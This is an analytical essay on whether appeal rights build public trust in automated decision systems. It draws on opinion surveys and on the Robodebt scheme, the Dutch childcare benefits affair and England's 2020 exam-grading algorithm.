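The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint study with the Alan Turing Institute, reports on a survey of 3,513 people in the UK. When asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with AI, 65% chose procedures for appealing against AI decisions. Respondents could choose several answers, and only laws and regulations were more popular, at 72%. Information about how a system had reached a decision about them was chosen by 61%. The survey ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024 and drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel.

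A much larger study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG produced an even higher figure. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 84% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if there were human intervention to "correct, override, or challenge" its output.

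That ending covers more than an appeal. An engineer who overrides a faulty system would satisfy it, even if the person affected had no say. Most respondents also agreed with every other safeguard on the list, from 74% for checks by an independent third party to 86% for a right to keep one's data out of the system. Few people would say that a safeguard makes them less willing to trust something, so the 84% is weak evidence of how much an appeal in particular matters.

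### Wanting an appeal and trusting more because of one

Neither survey compared people who had an appeal with people who did not. The experiment on content moderation suggests that a respondent who distrusts AI could want an appeal, get one, and still distrust AI just as much.

The Melbourne researchers had surveyed 17 of the same countries in 2022. Over the next two years, the share who said that safeguards would make them more willing to trust AI rose from 72% to 80%, while the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Respondents' opinion of whether existing laws were adequate did not change overall, so people may have wanted safeguards more because they trusted AI less and had seen no improvement in the laws. If so, the growing demand for appeals partly reflects distrust and does not predict how much trust an appeal would create.

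KPMG also reports a strong correlation (0.67) between trusting AI and thinking that its regulation is adequate. But 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their country, so most cannot have been judging specific legal rights. Some may have had a general sense that someone was in charge, which is what Knowles and Richards think matters to the public. Others may like AI and assume that the rules are fine.

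Many people also do not know that these systems exist, and they cannot worry about a missing appeal against software they have never heard of. Only 18% of the British respondents had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. Concern about the welfare systems still rose from 44% in the 2022–23 survey to 59% in 2024. Since so few respondents had heard of these systems, most of that concern must have come from the idea of such a system or from the survey's description of it.

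Newer surveys show the same wish for human involvement. In a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 American adults, described in The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 about AI in healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that, of the tasks in the survey, people were least receptive to AI deciding insurance claims. These respondents may want a person to make the original decision, which a later appeal would not give them.

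### What people say they would do about a wrong decision

In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) at the research organisation RAND asked whether people would take action. They gave 5,000 Americans two stories. In the first, a well-qualified applicant did not get a job. In the second, a state agency wrongly flagged a claim for unemployment benefits as possible fraud and refused to pay someone who was entitled to them. The researchers randomly attributed each decision to either software or people.

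Respondents judged software much more harshly than staff. In the job story, 65% thought the process was unfair when software had assessed the applicant, and 23% did when staff had. In the benefits story, the figures were 70% and 42%. The wording was otherwise almost identical, so the difference is good evidence that people hold software to a stricter standard, at least when the result is bad.

Among those who thought the benefits decision was unfair, 87% said they would be likely to complain or appeal if software had made it, and 80% if officials had. Fewer would probably do so in practice. American patients with HealthCare.gov insurance appeal fewer than 1% of refused claims, though the comparison is rough because many of those refusals are correct or involve small sums. The main obstacle for real claimants is working out from a letter that they are entitled to the money, and survey respondents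 had already read that the claimant was.

Treyger and colleagues did not vary whether an appeal was available, so their results cannot show whether offering one would have raised trust. The results suggest, however, that bad experiences can lower people's opinion of AI decisions in general. About 57% of respondents who read two stories about decisions made by people wanted greater oversight of AI, compared with 80% of those who read two stories about decisions made by software.

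### How Robodebt created false debts

Many Australians did experience something like the second story. The government began piloting its Robodebt scheme in April 2015 and stopped relying on the scheme's method of calculating debts in November 2019. In that time the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

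The method was income averaging. The benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a yearly total. The Department of Human Services divided that total by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student worked full-time from July to December, earned A$26,000 and claimed nothing. From January to June she had no income and correctly received A$500 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Her benefit should then have been:

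500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight

The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, and would demand A$5,850. She owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but those with steady full-time pay seldom need these benefits. An expert who analysed the method for the later inquiry writes in Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

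The department had previously checked such mismatches with employers. Under Robodebt, it asked the recipient to explain them, and if she did not reply or could not find her payslips, it used the average. The scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left more than five years earlier. The student would have had to prove that she had earned nothing between January and June, when she had no payslips. In its report, as reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the inquiry criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of placing this burden on recipients.

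Officials had early warning that the method might be unlawful. The Law Society Journal reports that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, repeatedly told the Department of Human Services that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would use averaging.

### Why tribunal rulings did not stop Robodebt

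People who received a debt notice could ask the department to review it and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Some appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt and that the recipient did not have to disprove the debt. Other members reached similar conclusions. Bill Shorten dates the first such rulings to 2016 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He was not a neutral witness, because he was a Labor minister attacking earlier Coalition governments.

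The department cancelled or recalculated the debts in these cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal's first-level rulings bound the department only in the case being decided, and the tribunal did not publish them. An appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made the cases public, but the department did not appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

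Robodebt's appeal process worked for the people who used it, but other recipients had no way to read the rulings, so one person's win did not help others with the same kind of debt. Each person had to discover the legal flaw again, and those who assumed the government must be right paid their debts.

The scheme ended when a case reached a public court. Deanna Amato, with the help of a legal aid organisation, challenged a debt of about A$2,750, for which the government had taken her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that an average was not enough to establish the debt.

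### What the royal commission found and what people received

In August 2022 Australia's new government set up a royal commission into the Robodebt scheme, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) lists 303 hours of hearings, 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents. Prime Minister Albanese's statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and made many people feel like criminals.

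Several reforms proposed by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would repair the appeals process. The benefits agency would stop collecting a debt while the person disputed it, where the law allowed. The tribunal would publish rulings with wider legal significance, and staff would bring them to senior officials. People affected by automated decisions would have a clear path to review, and independent experts could examine the algorithms. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

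In May 2020 the government promised to refund the money people had paid, about A$750 million. That November it agreed to pay a further A$112 million to settle a class action, an average of less than A$300 per person. Evidence from the royal commission then led the claimants to seek more, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025, nine years after some recipients were given their debts, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, an average of somewhat over A$1,000 each.

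No survey appears to have measured recipients' trust both before their first debt notice and after the refund. The evidence about them is testimony, in which they described fear, shame and a reluctance to deal with the benefits agency again. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. This testimony is strong evidence of harm, but it can't show how common each reaction was or how people would have felt if the department had admitted its mistake in the first month.

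Figures for the whole population are no substitute. Surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that the share of Australians with high or moderately high trust in the national government rose from 38% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, the year of the commission's report. Approval of the inquiry may have contributed to the rise, but so may the election of a different government between the two surveys. Both surveys also took place after the scheme had ended, so they don't show how trust changed while it was running.

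### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents could also appeal, but for years the highest court in these cases agreed with the government.

Dutch parents can receive a benefit in advance that covers most of the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why a score was high. Officials therefore could not answer parents who asked what they had done wrong.

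The score only selected people for a check, and the rule applied next ruined them. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare cost, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family's childcare cost €13,000, the benefit covered €12,000, and the parents could prove that they had paid only €900 of their €1,000 share. A proportional reduction for the missing €100 would have cost them about €92, but under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay the full €12,000.

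Parents whom the authority accused of intent or gross negligence could also lose the chance to repay in affordable instalments. The authority stopped some families' benefits because it suspected their childcare agency, without properly examining each case. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised this treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation, but most waited years for it.

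Going to court did not help much. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the law required full repayment. Some lower courts tried to soften the rule but could not keep this up against the higher court. In October 2019 the Council of State ruled that the same law did allow a proportionate amount. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. A parent who appealed in 2015 had a hearing before independent judges and still lost, because the judges applied a rule that the Council of State would abandon four years later.

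In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the money did not go to parents.

Recognised victims are entitled to at least €30,000, and the state has cancelled or paid off many of their debts. People with larger losses can claim more, though those claims have moved slowly. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the deadline at the start of 2024, and the authorities have recognised more than half of them as victims. The expected cost has grown from around €500 million to many billions. The minimum is far more than the loss of a family that repaid a few hundred euros, but it may be too little for one that lost its home over a €12,000 demand.

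As with Robodebt, most of what is known about the victims' trust comes from testimony, and it is hard to draw conclusions about everyone else. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats in the election two months after the government resigned. This does not show that the public still trusted the tax authority, because people vote for many reasons and the election took place during the pandemic. But it suggests that a scandal that devastates its victims may not have an equally large effect on the country.

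International comparisons also do not show whether the scandals lowered trust in AI. The Netherlands and Australia were both in the bottom quarter of the 47 countries for willingness to trust AI in late 2024, but Finland and Japan came last, and neither had a scandal on this scale. KPMG also found that worry about AI had risen steeply among the Dutch since 2022, by which time the affair had already brought down the government.

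### England's exam grades in 2020

Students in England got a faster result with less recourse. The pandemic had closed schools and cancelled exams, so teachers predicted each student's grades and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used an algorithm to fit these rankings to a distribution based largely on the school's past results. The algorithm could mark down a brilliant student because their school had never had a top grade. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' predicted grades, which tended to help private schools.

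When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Students could not appeal their grades themselves. Their school could appeal on narrow grounds, such as a mistake in the data, but not because it thought a student deserved a higher grade. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them within hours.

Students protested, and within four days, on 17 August, the government gave them their teachers' predicted grades unless the algorithm's were higher. The change applied to everyone, including students who had never complained. Hundreds of thousands of Australians could not get a similar correction from tribunals in four years.

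The students had several advantages over Robodebt recipients. They all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Their parents and schools supported them, and universities were about to give away their places. A Robodebt recipient got a letter at home, often could not tell whether it was right, and might have been too ashamed to mention it. If Ofqual had sent out grades one at a time over four years, students might have blamed themselves.

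| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | England's exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | Available, and often successful for those who used it | Available, but the highest court upheld full repayment until 2019 | None for students, and only narrow grounds for schools |
| Effect on other people | Almost none | Almost none before 2019 | Not applicable |
| What forced the change | A public court case and a class action | Journalists, members of parliament and a change in the case law | Protest |
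| Time until the change | More than four years | Many years | Four days |

The quick reversal did not repair everything. Some students had already lost a university place, and the more generous grades gave about 38% of A-level entries an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. The reversal also doesn't show that acting quickly preserved public trust, since students may remember the first result better than the second. It does show that people without an individual appeal can still get a remedy if enough of them can see the same mistake at the same time.

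### How one failure affects trust in other systems

When one automated system fails, people may also lose trust in unrelated ones. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung report 13 studies with 3,724 participants. Participants learned that an algorithm or a person working for the government had made a mistake, for example in allocating disability benefits. They then judged how likely another algorithm or person was to make one. An algorithm's failure lowered confidence in the other algorithm more than a person's failure lowered confidence in the other person.

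Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans are. People accept that the next caseworker may be careful even if the last one was careless, but when one program miscalculates a benefit, they suspect that another will make mistakes too, even if a different company wrote it for a different purpose.

The RAND study shows a similar pattern, though it was not designed to test this idea. Among respondents who read about software in the benefits story, 74% thought the process was unfair if software had also made the earlier hiring decision, compared with 65% if people had made it. Reading about people twice had no such effect. Among respondents who read about officials in the benefits story, 40% thought the process was unfair if people had also made the hiring decision, compared with 43% if software had made it.

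This spillover makes it harder for a single organisation to earn trust by offering a good appeal. Ana Ruiz's bank might correct its mistakes within a week and still lose customers' confidence because of a benefits scandal. Similarly, a government agency with no appeals process reduces trust in every other agency that uses software. However, Longoni and colleagues tested only the effect of hearing about a failure, not whether that effect shrinks when participants also hear that the victims quickly got their money back. Their study therefore can't show whether the missing remedy is to blame.

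The spillover may also weaken outside a survey, where weeks pass between news reports. But it could instead be stronger, because survey participants read a few sentences about strangers, while Australians could follow months of hearings about people like themselves.

### Other causes of distrust in these cases

Robodebt and the Dutch affair combined an unlawful or disproportionate demand with a failure to put it right. Separating their effects on trust would require a comparison with people who faced a similar demand that the authority cancelled promptly. Suppose recipients rate their trust in the agency at 6 out of 10 before a false debt, and that this falls to 4 if the agency cancels the debt within a week and to 2.5 if they have to fight it for years. The false debt would then account for 2 points of the loss, and the failure to correct it promptly for another 1.5. A researcher who interviewed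 recipients only after the scandal would measure just the 2.5, and so could not tell how much each had reduced trust.

A lack of recourse also makes the harm itself worse, so even that division would be too simple. A false debt that would cause a week of distress if corrected quickly can lead to someone losing their home if it lasts four years. Part of the harm in a long scandal therefore results from the missing remedy, and treating the two as separate causes would underestimate the remedy's importance.

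The effect of official denial on trust is harder to isolate. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. During that time ministers defended it, and one warned on television that people with welfare debts might go to prison. The government also gave the media personal information about recipients who had criticised the scheme. A better appeals form might not have restored the trust of people who lost it because of these actions. In the Netherlands, parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out.

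Denial and missing remedies tend to occur together, since an organisation that insists it is right has no reason to repay anyone. But a benefits office could admit a mistake immediately and lack the money to compensate people, or it could pay them quietly while denying everything. Neither of these happened in the two scandals, so we cannot tell from them whether denial or the lack of a remedy matters more.

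Most Australians never received a Robodebt notice and learned about the false debts, the ignored tribunal rulings and the deaths from the same press reports. If their trust fell, any of these could be the reason. More coverage could even make a good remedy appear to reduce trust, because the public also learns what went wrong from the court cases and inquiries that bring repayment.

Low trust before any harm occurred may explain part of what the surveys and the victims report. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) describes a survey of more than 2,000 British adults in which only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 68% of people on lower incomes were uncomfortable with AI making decisions about their lives, compared with 63%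 of everyone. People on lower incomes are also more likely to claim benefits, so many victims of a faulty benefits system may have distrusted it before it harmed them.

Researchers could have learned more from Robodebt by comparing people who won at the tribunal in 2017 with people who had similar debts and waited until 2020 for a refund. If the first group later trusted the agency more, the faster remedy would be one possible reason. But people who appealed probably had more confidence or better help to begin with. The refunds also came during the pandemic, a few months after the government had roughly doubled unemployment payments, and that increase could itself have improved recipients' opinion of the government.

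The cases are much better evidence about how long a harm lasts than about trust. The department kept averaging incomes under Robodebt because losing an appeal cancelled only one debt, and Dutch parents kept losing because the courts had ruled out the argument that would have won their cases. Both scandals are consistent with the claim that missing remedies cause distrust, but they would probably look much the same if people had been reacting only to the false accusations and the denials. The cases also count against a simple version of the claim, in which any right of appeal is enough to prevent distrust, because Robodebt recipients and Dutch parents had that right throughout.
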